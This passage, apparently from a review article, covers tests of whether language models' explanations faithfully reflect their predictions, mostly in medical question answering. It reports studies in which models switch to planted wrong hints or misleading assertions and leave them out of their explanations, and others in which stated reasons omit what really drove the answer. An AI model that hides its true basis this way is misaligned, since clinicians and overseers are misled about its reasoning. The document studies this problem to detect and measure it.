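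phi-CCT = √k (TPR − FPR) / √[(k × TPR + FPR)(k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)]

With 50 insertions of each kind, k is 1, and the same hit and false-alarm rates give 0.60 instead of 0.41, although the model is no more faithful. In one of Siegel and colleagues' experiments, only 1.4% of insertions changed the prediction. At that level, the same rates would give 0.17.

When few insertions influence the prediction, mentioning one that had no influence lowers the faithfulness score more than omitting one that did, which favors short explanations. Siegel and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B seemed more faithful when they asked it to be concise.

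Their remedy is F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", with one version that doesn't specify a length. Each version gives a point with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The score is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains these points and three fixed corners:

F-AUROC = area of hull{(0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (FPR₁, TPR₁), …, (FPR₅, TPR₅)}

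The area runs from 0.5 to 1. Because each rate is calculated within its own row of the table, the balance between the rows doesn't affect it. If the example's rates were the only point, the area would be (1 + 0.80 − 0.20)/2 = 0.80 for both sets of insertions, which matches the original test's score only by coincidence. Copying the input gives the point (1, 1) and an area of 0.5.

A weakness of F-AUROC is that the score can't fall below 0.5. Random errors in the points used to calculate it therefore tend to raise it, and a model that consistently mentions the wrong words looks no worse than one that mentions words at random. The phi-CCT would give the first model a negative score.

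The proportion of insertions that change the prediction matters when comparing papers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an insertion exactly when it changed the prediction. They tested the models on equal numbers of insertions that did and did not change it, which should produce higher scores than the same behavior would on a natural mix. For random words, the trained models reached a phi-CCT of 0.536 and 0.404. The paper's headline figure is 0.664, for inserted opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". However, the paper reports identical scores for a separate experiment in which models only answered yes or no when asked whether the insertion had influenced them, so one set may be a copying error.

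### Larger models score higher

Siegel and colleagues used these metrics in an unusually broad study of 75 models from 13 families. The paper gives their size range as 500 million to 72 billion parameters, but its list includes a model with 110 billion. Forty-one of the models had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers ran the models on three tasks, e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, both with the explanation before the prediction and with it after.

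They made 20,000 insertions per dataset, each a single adjective or adverb. Random words often produce nonsense, so they had a language model rank the edited sentences by naturalness and kept the top 5%. They had first tried the top 20%, but many of those sentences were still very odd.

Larger models had a higher F-AUROC than smaller ones in the same family. All the metrics rose with a model's accuracy on the tasks, and F-AUROC was the most closely related to accuracy.

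None of these tasks is clinical, though other researchers have run similar tests on medical questions. Siegel and colleagues suggest why the result might not carry over to harder cases. If a problem has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, and a model trained to write plausible explanations will probably describe it. The explanation is then accurate even if the model has no insight into its own decision. The invented case is different because the ward code drove the prediction, and a plausible explanation would leave it out.

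The trend with size doesn't appear in every study either. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) compared 11 open models and didn't find a relationship with size, but couldn't rule one out.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

A good explanation should also help a reader anticipate the model's answers in other cases. If the stated deciding factor is age, the reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. Researchers call this property simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using a second model as the reader.

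In their design, the model under test gets a short description of a person, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it. The second model, the predictor, sees all this except the explanation, plus a description of a similar person. It guesses what the first model will answer for that person. It then guesses again with the explanation in view. If its accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

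NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the NSG was 9.55/27.5, or about 35%. The predictor made about a third fewer errors when it had the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of descriptions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets, and averaged the results over five predictors. Three datasets cover heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. The other four cover employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. For most of the datasets, the second description in each pair was of a real person from the same data who differed from the first in at most two features. Using real people matters in medicine because an earlier method, which edited descriptions artificially, had produced medically inconsistent breast cancer patients.

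Every model's explanations helped, with NSG ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%. Average NSG was highest on the diabetes data (42.8%) and lowest on the moral dilemmas (6.0%). Scores rose with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but the small Gemma 3 4B scored highest overall, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

Some explanations made predictions worse. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In the breast cancer data, this was 1.83 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A difference in the degree of malignancy, the feature with the most influence on the answers, didn't make it more likely.

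A further experiment complicates the positive result. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer, the NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The drop was statistically significant in all five families, and they see it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

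But this also means that explanations from a model given only the input and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Models may share decision criteria, which would let one model explain another's answer correctly without access to how the other reached it. The explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes in the answer. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18.2% when given the explanation. A high NSG therefore doesn't show that a model's explanation would mention an unexpected factor it had used, such as a ward code.

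### Answers that change by themselves

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that language models give of their own answers. It is a position paper without experiments, but several of its objections can be checked against other studies.

A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a prediction may change for reasons unrelated to the insertion. If 5 of the 10 changes in the table above would have happened anyway, a perfectly faithful model would mention the inserted word only in the other 5 cases and would score 0.50 on the original test.

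Siegel and colleagues reduced this problem by always taking the most probable token. That may not be enough for models that run on a company's servers, since Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that the outputs of these models can vary even on supposedly deterministic settings.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this variation affects simulatability. They ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most common answer. That predictor would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with measured values of 35.6% and 34.9%. The objection is valid, but variation accounts for only about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. In a counterfactual test, researchers can also rerun the original input several times to see how often the answer changes without any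 edit.

### Prompts and edits that disturb the decision

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking for an explanation can affect the prediction and make it less accurate. This doesn't invalidate a comparison in which both runs include the same request, but the result may not apply to a hospital that gets its risk predictions from a prompt that doesn't ask for reasons.

Cheah and colleagues avoided much of this problem by generating the prediction in one context, then pasting it into another to generate the explanation. Mayne and colleagues tried three wordings of their prompt on Qwen3-32B and got NSGs of 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, differences within the margin of error. But all three prompts required an explanation, so this shows only that the wording made little difference.

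Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change a model's answer, so an inserted word might have an effect simply by disturbing the text. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B judged whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. It initially assigned a 99.8% probability to the text leaving this open. After the researchers described a nearby building as "greyish", it assigned a 93.8% probability to the man being outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the building's color.

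That explanation is unfaithful, even if the edit is silly, because the word changed the answer. It is unclear whether a failure on "greyish" is evidence of how the model would explain a prediction based on blood pressure. Comparisons between real patients, as in Mayne and colleagues' study, are better evidence.

Conversely, a model may keep its answer after researchers delete the words its explanation cites, perhaps because it relies on general knowledge from training. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. But the answer can also stay the same because the model had two sufficient reasons for it. If low blood pressure and high lactate would each justify a high-risk prediction, removing either one doesn't change the prediction, even though an explanation that cites both may be right. Tests that change one thing at a time can't detect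 that each reason was sufficient.

### What a missing mention means

The counterfactual tests assume that if an explanation mentions something, it presents that thing as important. Siegel and colleagues detect mentions by searching for the inserted word or another word with the same stem. This misses synonyms, and it counts a sentence like "the ward is irrelevant to his risk" as presenting the ward as important. They tried using a language model to catch such cases, but early results suggested that it would introduce other errors. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 test cases by hand and found no paraphrases, but that may not hold for newer models, which write longer and more varied prose.

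An explanation might also omit something to be brief. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many explanations that seem unfaithful are only incomplete. Like Lewis-Lim and colleagues, they planted hints in multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of cases.

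They then generated many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was in the metadata or was black squares next to an option, generating more answers hardly raised the chance.

If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, Gemma would reach 0.9 with 16 attempts. But a doctor normally sees only one explanation, which would then leave out the hint 87% of the time.

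Zaman and Srivastava also found that many of the failed explanations passed other tests. One test replaces the chain of thought with three dots to see if the answer changes, and another makes the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could check passed the second test. But both tests concern causal faithfulness, so three sentences about frailty could pass them and still leave out the role of the ward code.

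Some omissions are harmless, since no explanation can list every influence on a prediction. But in these experiments the hint was the only difference between the two inputs, and the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. An explanation that omits the hint leaves out information the reader needs, regardless of whether it counts as unfaithful or merely incomplete.

### Consistent outputs and inner workings

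Parcalabescu and Frank argue, more fundamentally, that most of these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because researchers don't examine the model's internal processes. A model could use quite different processes to predict and to explain, and still give an explanation that matches its prediction. They propose CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation and then compares the two patterns, but they don't claim that it measures faithfulness either.

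The evidence needed to show that an explanation is faithful depends on what faithfulness requires. If changing the ward code changes the prediction, the code influenced the prediction, whatever happened inside the model. An explanation that names the code is faithful in the sense that it identifies the right factor. It may still be right by luck, for instance if the model mentions the ward in every explanation, so a correlation over many cases is better evidence than a single success. A claim that the text describes the model's reasoning step by step would need evidence from inside the model.

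Parcalabescu and Frank also found that different tests gave different results for the same models and data. The same problem affects simpler explanations that only score or highlight parts of the input. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers say which test produced it and what they changed in the input.

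## What faithfulness tests have found in medical question answering

Most faithfulness tests in medicine use exam questions. Some remove a clue from the question to see whether the answer changes. Others add a misleading hint to see whether the explanation mentions it. Models mostly do poorly, but the removal tests can make an explanation look less faithful than it is.

### Removing one concept at a time

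Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested models on 30 MedQA questions that describe a patient. Their method has four steps:

1. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question, such as the patient's age, vital signs or medical history. It found 314 in all, about ten per question.
2. For each concept, GPT-4o rewrites the question so that a reader can't tell what its value was, and leaves the rest alone.
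3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, giving its reasoning each time.
4. GPT-4o reads the explanations and decides which concepts they present as having influenced the answer. A concept that an explanation mentions only to dismiss doesn't count.

The causal effect (CE) of a concept is the difference between the model's answers before and after the removal. Write P(y) for the probability of answer y to the original question x, and P′(y) for its probability once concept C is gone. Then

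CE(x, C) = Σ_y P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)]

The effect is zero if the removal changes nothing. If a model chose option A 90% of the time and option B 10% of the time, and the removal changed both to 50%, the effect would be 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these effects and how often the explanations cite each concept. The score for the whole question set is the average of these scores. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of each effect, so Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes concepts of the same type, such as symptoms, have effects of similar size.

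GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 (90% credible interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o scored 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The two newer models scored lower, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance.

In one question, a 19-year-old woman with anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure is low, she refuses food, and she is "alert and oriented". Claude usually recommended cognitive-behavioral therapy, but when the words about her mental state were removed, it usually recommended in-patient psychiatric care. Her mental state had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), yet none of Claude's explanations cited it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Her mental state is a sensible basis for the choice, but a reader of the explanations would have thought that Claude based it on her blood pressure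 and pulse.

Another question describes a man with a body temperature of 32°C and asks which drug is the likely cause. Removing the detail that his apartment was cold had an effect of 1.32 on Claude's answers, over three times that of any other concept, but only 16% of the explanations cited the cold apartment.

The score is a correlation, so it does not measure how large the effects are. GPT-4o scored 0.85 on a question about a heart attack, although the most influential concept in the question had an effect of only 0.05. In the three medical questions that the paper reports in detail, no effect on GPT-4o was above 0.06. With effects this small, chance can change the correlation a lot. Matton and colleagues also found errors in 10% of the 50 rewritten questions they checked. One of these asked about the origin of a mass after GPT-4o had deleted the scan that detected it.

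### Redacting the clues behind each step

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps per question, each with an exact quotation from the question text. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps.

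They take this as a sign that most of the steps were justifications added after the fact. But they deleted the clue from the question, not the step from the reasoning, and the question can contain the same information elsewhere. In the paper's example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the next sentence, which says that he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, so a good doctor would give the same diagnosis either way.

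Redactions did more harm than good overall, although Afolabi and colleagues also report that redactions improved answers more often than they harmed them. Their comparison is misleading because ChatGPT had been right on 92 questions and wrong on only 8. Where it had been wrong, 31% of redactions made it right, and where it had been right, 5% made it wrong. On average, that is about 2.5 answers corrected and 4.6 made wrong, so accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Redactions also did more harm than good for the other two models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) nevertheless repeats that removing steps helped about as often as it hurt.

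In another experiment, the researchers showed the models three sample questions whose right answer was always option B. This pattern had little effect on the models' answers. When the right answer to the next question was a different option, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

Hints give clearer evidence. If a model is usually right without the hint and gives the hinted wrong answer with it, there isn't much doubt about the cause. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions. These are the results when the hint was wrong:

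| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Gave the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude mentioned the hint more often than the other models did, but it gave the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. It never mentioned the hint when the hint was correct.

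The researchers looked for mentions of the hint by searching for phrases such as "based on the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones. The prompt also allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning. The hint came from the user, so a model might reasonably have relied on it, but that would not excuse leaving it out of the explanation.

An earlier benchmark, *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025), tested more types of hint. It used 1,804 multiple-choice questions and seven types of hint, including a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline and the model's own supposed earlier answer. Each type came in two versions that favored different options. A second model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Of the seven models tested, QwQ-32B acknowledged the most hints, up to 84%, while GPT-4o acknowledged 20% to 30%. When the hint was the model's own supposed earlier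 answer, the average acknowledgment rate was below 10%.

The formula printed in the paper can't have produced these figures. It gives the share of all hinted questions on which the model both switched to the hinted answer and acknowledged the hint:

Faithfulness = P(switched and acknowledged)

This formula would give a score of zero both to a model that never followed a hint and to one that followed every hint and concealed it. QwQ-32B could reach 84% only by switching at least 84% of the time, yet Ji and colleagues report that it resisted hints better than average. They probably calculated P(acknowledged | switched), the share of switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. If a model switches on 20 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 16 of those cases, the printed formula gives 16% and the second gives 80%.

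In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) ran a larger test of GPT-5.4 and two open models on 8,627 questions. They added one sentence to each question, either asserting that a wrong option was right or giving made-up medical evidence for it. The bare assertion was more effective. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the fake evidence. The effect of the assertion also depended on its supposed source. Attributing it to an authority raised the choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to a patient raised it by only 4.

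On a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's responses to the assertion didn't mention it. Some of these rejected the assertion, so mentioning it was less necessary. But 61% of the responses that didn't mention it gave the asserted answer, or about 53% of all responses. With fake evidence, only 2% of the responses that didn't mention the evidence gave the wrong answer. This is expected, since a model that argues from a piece of evidence will usually repeat it.

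The open models' full reasoning was much more informative than their final responses and mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. A second model, given this reasoning and guidance on what to look for, detected as many as 78% of the corrupted answers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It detected at most 32% from the final responses alone. Leading companies withhold the full reasoning, so a doctor who uses their models sees only the less informative text.

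Reasoning that never mentions a hint can still pass the hint's influence on to the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such cases from a 14-billion-parameter model, cut the reasoning off at various points, and pasted the first part after the same question without the hint. The model then finished the reasoning 30 times from each point. When the original hint was fake evidence, the wrong answer reached a 50% chance about a third of the way through the reasoning. When it was a bare assertion, this took until nearly three quarters of the way through. The reasoning was therefore faithful in the causal sense, since it affected the answer, but not in the explanatory sense, since it didn't reveal why the model was moving toward that answer.

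### Ratings by physicians and laypeople

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' replies to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a forum for medical questions. The raters didn't know which model had written which reply. Average scores, from 1 to 5, were:

| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
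| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Logical consistency (physicians) | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Potential harm, lower is better (physicians) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness (laypeople) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (laypeople) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy among the three models, but the laypeople trusted all three about equally. Across the 30 posts, the correlation between laypeople's trust and physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.03 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. For ChatGPT and Gemini, trust was related to how logical the physicians found the reply, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.45, so laypeople can trust a logical reply even when it is inaccurate.

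The comparison between models puts Claude at a slight disadvantage because the researchers capped its output at 300 tokens. The paper presents the ratings as evidence about faithfulness, but they also measure plausibility, by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument.

### The newborn and the missing diagnosis

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler removal test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered each question and cited the key concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked it again. They report that deleting a cited concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases on average, although the paper's figures for each model imply about 25%.

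In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question is what further evaluation would probably find. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, explaining that the baby has DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts.

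| Cited concept | Answer after deletion | Verdict in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five deletions changed the answer, so the score is 0.60. But the case as printed doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, which is the model's own diagnosis, or hypoparathyroidism, which is another name for the answer it chose, so it's unclear what the researchers deleted. If they deleted nothing, the model gave a different answer to the same question. If they deleted the answer option, the model had to choose another. Neither would show that the answer depended on the diagnosis. To test that, they would have had to change the diagnosis in the model's reasoning, not in the question.

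GPT-4o-mini's answer to this case was also unstable. The researchers had the question reworded three times, and one version changed the answer. If any edit had a one-in-three chance of changing the answer, at least three of five deletions would change it about 21% of the time by luck. Three rewordings are too few to estimate that chance well, and the one that changed the answer seems to have replaced the jaw and palate with the less specific "distinct facial features".

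The results for all 150 questions raise the same doubt:

| Model | Answer changed after deleting a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |

On average, deleting a cited concept changed the answer 25% of the time, and rewording the question changed it 22.5% of the time. For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording changed the answer at least as often as deletion did. The comparison is imperfect because a full rewording may disturb a model more than a small deletion does. Asking the unedited question again would be the natural control.

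The study also lacks a control for the citations themselves, because Bolla and colleagues deleted only concepts that the model had cited, which changed 23.3% of answers. The citations would be quite informative if deleting uncited concepts changed only 5% of answers, but worthless if it also changed 23.3%. Matton and colleagues avoided this problem by removing all 314 concepts, cited or not.

### Testing the "correctness paradox"

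In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla and colleagues claim that explanations are less faithful when the answer is right. The average faithfulness score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. They call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models often find the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it in clinical language.

A simpler explanation is that a model's answers vary more between runs on questions it gets wrong. Even if deleting a concept had no effect, a model that randomly picks one option 95% of the time and another 5% of the time would give different answers in 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²) = 9.5% of pairs of runs, and so would score 0.095. With a 70/30 split, the answers would differ in 42% of pairs, and the score would be 0.42.

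The data fit this explanation. Scores were lower when models answered more consistently over ten runs of the same question (a rank correlation of −0.466), and higher on harder questions. ChatGPT-5 showed a similar pattern in the redaction experiment, where its wrong answers changed far more easily than its right ones. A fair test of the paradox would compare correct and incorrect answers that were equally consistent. Bolla and colleagues had the repeated runs needed for this comparison, but their paper doesn't report it. Without it, the paradox is weak evidence that correct answers come with worse explanations.

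They also warn against trusting a diagnosis because two models agree on it. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. However, a single model asked the same question repeatedly shared only 3% to 13% of its cited concepts between runs. Much of the disagreement over concepts may just be different names for the same clue.

### When several clues each suffice

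A deeper problem for removal tests is redundancy. As with low blood pressure and high lactate in the earlier example, deleting one of two sufficient clues changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A system copies its input X to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

When X is 1, setting only A or only B to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning steps. If a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step blocks at most 1/k of them, so a model that uses all of them can look as if its reasoning has no effect on its answer.

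Exam questions are full of such clues because their writers want the findings to point to one answer. In the cheerleader's case, deleting the statement that she was anorexic had almost no effect on any of the three models. But the question still said that she refused meals and called herself fat, so a model could easily infer the anorexia. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can underestimate a concept's effect in this way. An explanation that cites her anorexia would therefore lose points for faithfulness even if the model had relied on it.

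Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to interpret an unchanged answer in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*. They edited questions from four medical benchmarks, for example by changing the patient's age, negating a finding or replacing "mild" with "severe". In 72.9% of cases, the model's reasoning didn't reflect the change and its answer stayed the same. They conclude that the reasoning is largely decorative. But two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore usually reasonable, and a model would even score better on Siegel and colleagues' correlation by not mentioning a detail that had no effect.

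One of their examples does show a failure of record support. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked how to prevent chronic mountain sickness, its reasoning was about acute mountain sickness instead, which is a fault regardless of what caused the answer.

Xu and colleagues also altered the reasoning directly by cutting it short, deleting steps or replacing key words, then let the model continue. Accuracy hardly changed in most of the 14 models. This is better evidence that the answers didn't depend on the written reasoning, although the models still had the question and could solve it again from scratch. The researchers note that reasoning can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it.

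The obvious remedy is to remove clues in combination, which Matton and colleagues, Afolabi and colleagues, and Bolla and colleagues all suggest for future work. With five clues, that means up to 31 edited questions instead of five. Researchers would also have to compare the effect of removing several cited clues with that of removing the same number of uncited ones, because any model will change its answer once enough of the case is missing.

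Redundancy among clues can explain why a cited clue seems to have no effect, but not why an explanation leaves out something that did have an effect, such as the cheerleader's mental state or a planted hint. The evidence that explanations omit real influences is therefore much stronger than the evidence that most of the reasons they give are false.

### Are larger models more faithful?

Siegel and colleagues found that larger models gave more faithful explanations on everyday sentences. These medical studies neither show that trend nor refute it. Matton and colleagues tested three models on medical questions, but the companies haven't disclosed the models' sizes, and the differences in their faithfulness were within the margin of error. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored highest, but the 8-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM beat the 27-billion-parameter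 MedGemma, perhaps only because OpenBioLLM's answers were so unstable. Xu and colleagues found no improvement with scale, but most of their models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Removal tests may also be biased against stronger models. A model with more medical knowledge can reach the diagnosis from fewer clues, so deleting one is less likely to change its answer, and it would score lower as a result.

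With hints, however, the larger models were no better at disclosure. Linzmayer and Elhadad found that GPT-5.4 resisted the bare assertion more often than the 14-billion-parameter model, choosing the wrong option 49% of the time rather than 73%. But GPT-5.4 left the assertion out of 87% of its responses, compared with 73% for the smaller model and 93% for the open 120-billion-parameter model. This fits Siegel and colleagues' caution that their result might not hold when the real reason for an answer isn't the natural one to give.

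### From exam questions to patient records

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* notes that the redaction test exists only for multiple-choice questions, with no version for free-text answers or for records that build up over time. The other tests here have the same gap. Misleading content in a patient's record looks like the rest of the record, not like a line that says "the correct answer is B". Linzmayer and Elhadad give the example of a wrong diagnosis that staff copy from note to note until it reads like confirmed history. None of these experiments tested whether a model would reveal in its explanation that it had relied on such an entry.

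Counting changed answers also works less well for risk predictions, since a fall from 0.82 to 0.60 could still count as "high".

Deleting a fact is also harder in a hospital record, which can repeat it in dozens of places, than in an exam question, which may state it once. To remove ward 7C from the invented patient's record, a researcher would have to find it in the transfer log, the nursing notes and the medication orders. If one mention remained, the prediction might not change, and the ward code would wrongly appear irrelevant.

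It may be better to replace the ward code than to delete it. Matton and colleagues point out that a model is more likely to use a new value than to guess the old one from context. They avoided replacements in MedQA because it's hard to say how a slightly different test result should affect a diagnosis. A ward code doesn't have this problem, because changing the man's recorded ward from 7C to 7B shouldn't change his risk of dying at all. If the prediction changes, the explanation ought to mention the ward.

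## Whether to ask for the prediction or the explanation first

Clinical papers differ on whether a model should give its prediction or its reasons first. The standard prompt in *EHR-RAG* (2026), a system for making predictions from long patient records, instructs the model to reason step by step and then answer. The system in *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* ranks the possible diagnoses first, and a language model then explains the top one but can't change the ranking. Whichever part comes first can influence the part that follows, but neither order guarantees a faithful explanation.

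### Three arrangements

As before, x is the record, y is the prediction and e is the explanation. In predict-then-explain, the probability of a given output is

P(y, e | x) = P(y | x) × P(e | x, y)

In explain-then-predict, it is

P(e, y | x) = P(e | x) × P(y | x, e)

In a less common arrangement, here called shared reasoning, the model first writes some reasoning r. It then produces the prediction and the explanation separately, without seeing one when it writes the other:

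P(r, y, e | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r) × P(e | x, r)

| Arrangement | What can influence the prediction | What can influence the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-explain | Record | Record, prediction |
| Explain-then-predict | Record, explanation | Record |
| Shared reasoning | Record, reasoning | Record, reasoning |

Probability theory allows any joint distribution over y and e to be split in either order. If a model had one fixed distribution over predictions and explanations, the order would therefore make no difference. But the two prompts are different inputs, and a model can respond to them with different distributions. When the explanation comes first, the overall probability of a prediction is an average over all the explanations the model might have written:

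P(y | x) = Σₑ P(e | x) × P(y | x, e)

Suppose the model in the invented case writes about frailty 70% of the time and then gives a 0.9 probability of death. The other 30% of the time, it writes about the normal temperature and gives 0.4. The average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, which needn't match the 0.82 it gives when asked for the prediction first. A doctor who runs the model once would see only 0.9 or 0.4. Siegel and colleagues found that models tended to be more confident after writing an explanation, so a probability given after an explanation may overstate the model's confidence.

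None of the arrangements guarantees faithfulness. In predict-then-explain, the model generates the explanation with its prediction in the input, and the explanation usually supports that prediction, whatever the prediction was based on. The rare-disease system selects the sentences of the case report that best match a profile of the top-ranked disease, so its explanation will tend to support whichever disease is ranked first.

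In explain-then-predict, the model can ignore its own explanation because it still has the record when it predicts. Ambsdorf notes that this order makes an explanation more faithful by design only if the prediction rests on the explanation alone, which means replacing P(y | x, e) with P(y | e). One of Camburu and colleagues' designs did this. Even then, this guarantees only causal faithfulness, because the explanation may leave out whatever led the model to write it.

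With shared reasoning, the model can't tailor the explanation to the prediction. But it can still draw on facts in the record that the reasoning leaves out, and the prediction and explanation may not match. Suppose the reasoning doesn't settle the case, and the prediction and explanation each independently favor high risk 70% of the time. They would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A mismatch would warn the doctor that the reasoning hadn't settled the case, whereas in predict-then-explain the explanation would follow the prediction.

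### Does explaining first make explanations more faithful?

Siegel and colleagues tested models on everyday sentences and found that explaining first didn't improve faithfulness and typically didn't improve accuracy either. They suggest that the models may not have needed to reason first to do these tasks. Earlier research had found that chain of thought helps a lot in mathematics but much less with other kinds of question. If a model can answer without its written reasoning, that reasoning may reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

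One of their examples shows that an explanation can come first and still be unfaithful. Qwen 2.5 72B was asked to pick the sentence that violates common sense, "She purchased four supermarket tickets" or "She purchased four thether tickets". It first generated the explanation that "thether" isn't a word, then picked the second sentence. When the researchers changed the first sentence to "She irritably purchased four supermarket tickets", the model's explanation was that supermarket tickets don't exist and "thether" is a typo for "theater", and it picked the first. Its confidence was close to 100% both times. The new explanation supports the new answer but doesn't mention "irritably", the only word that had changed.

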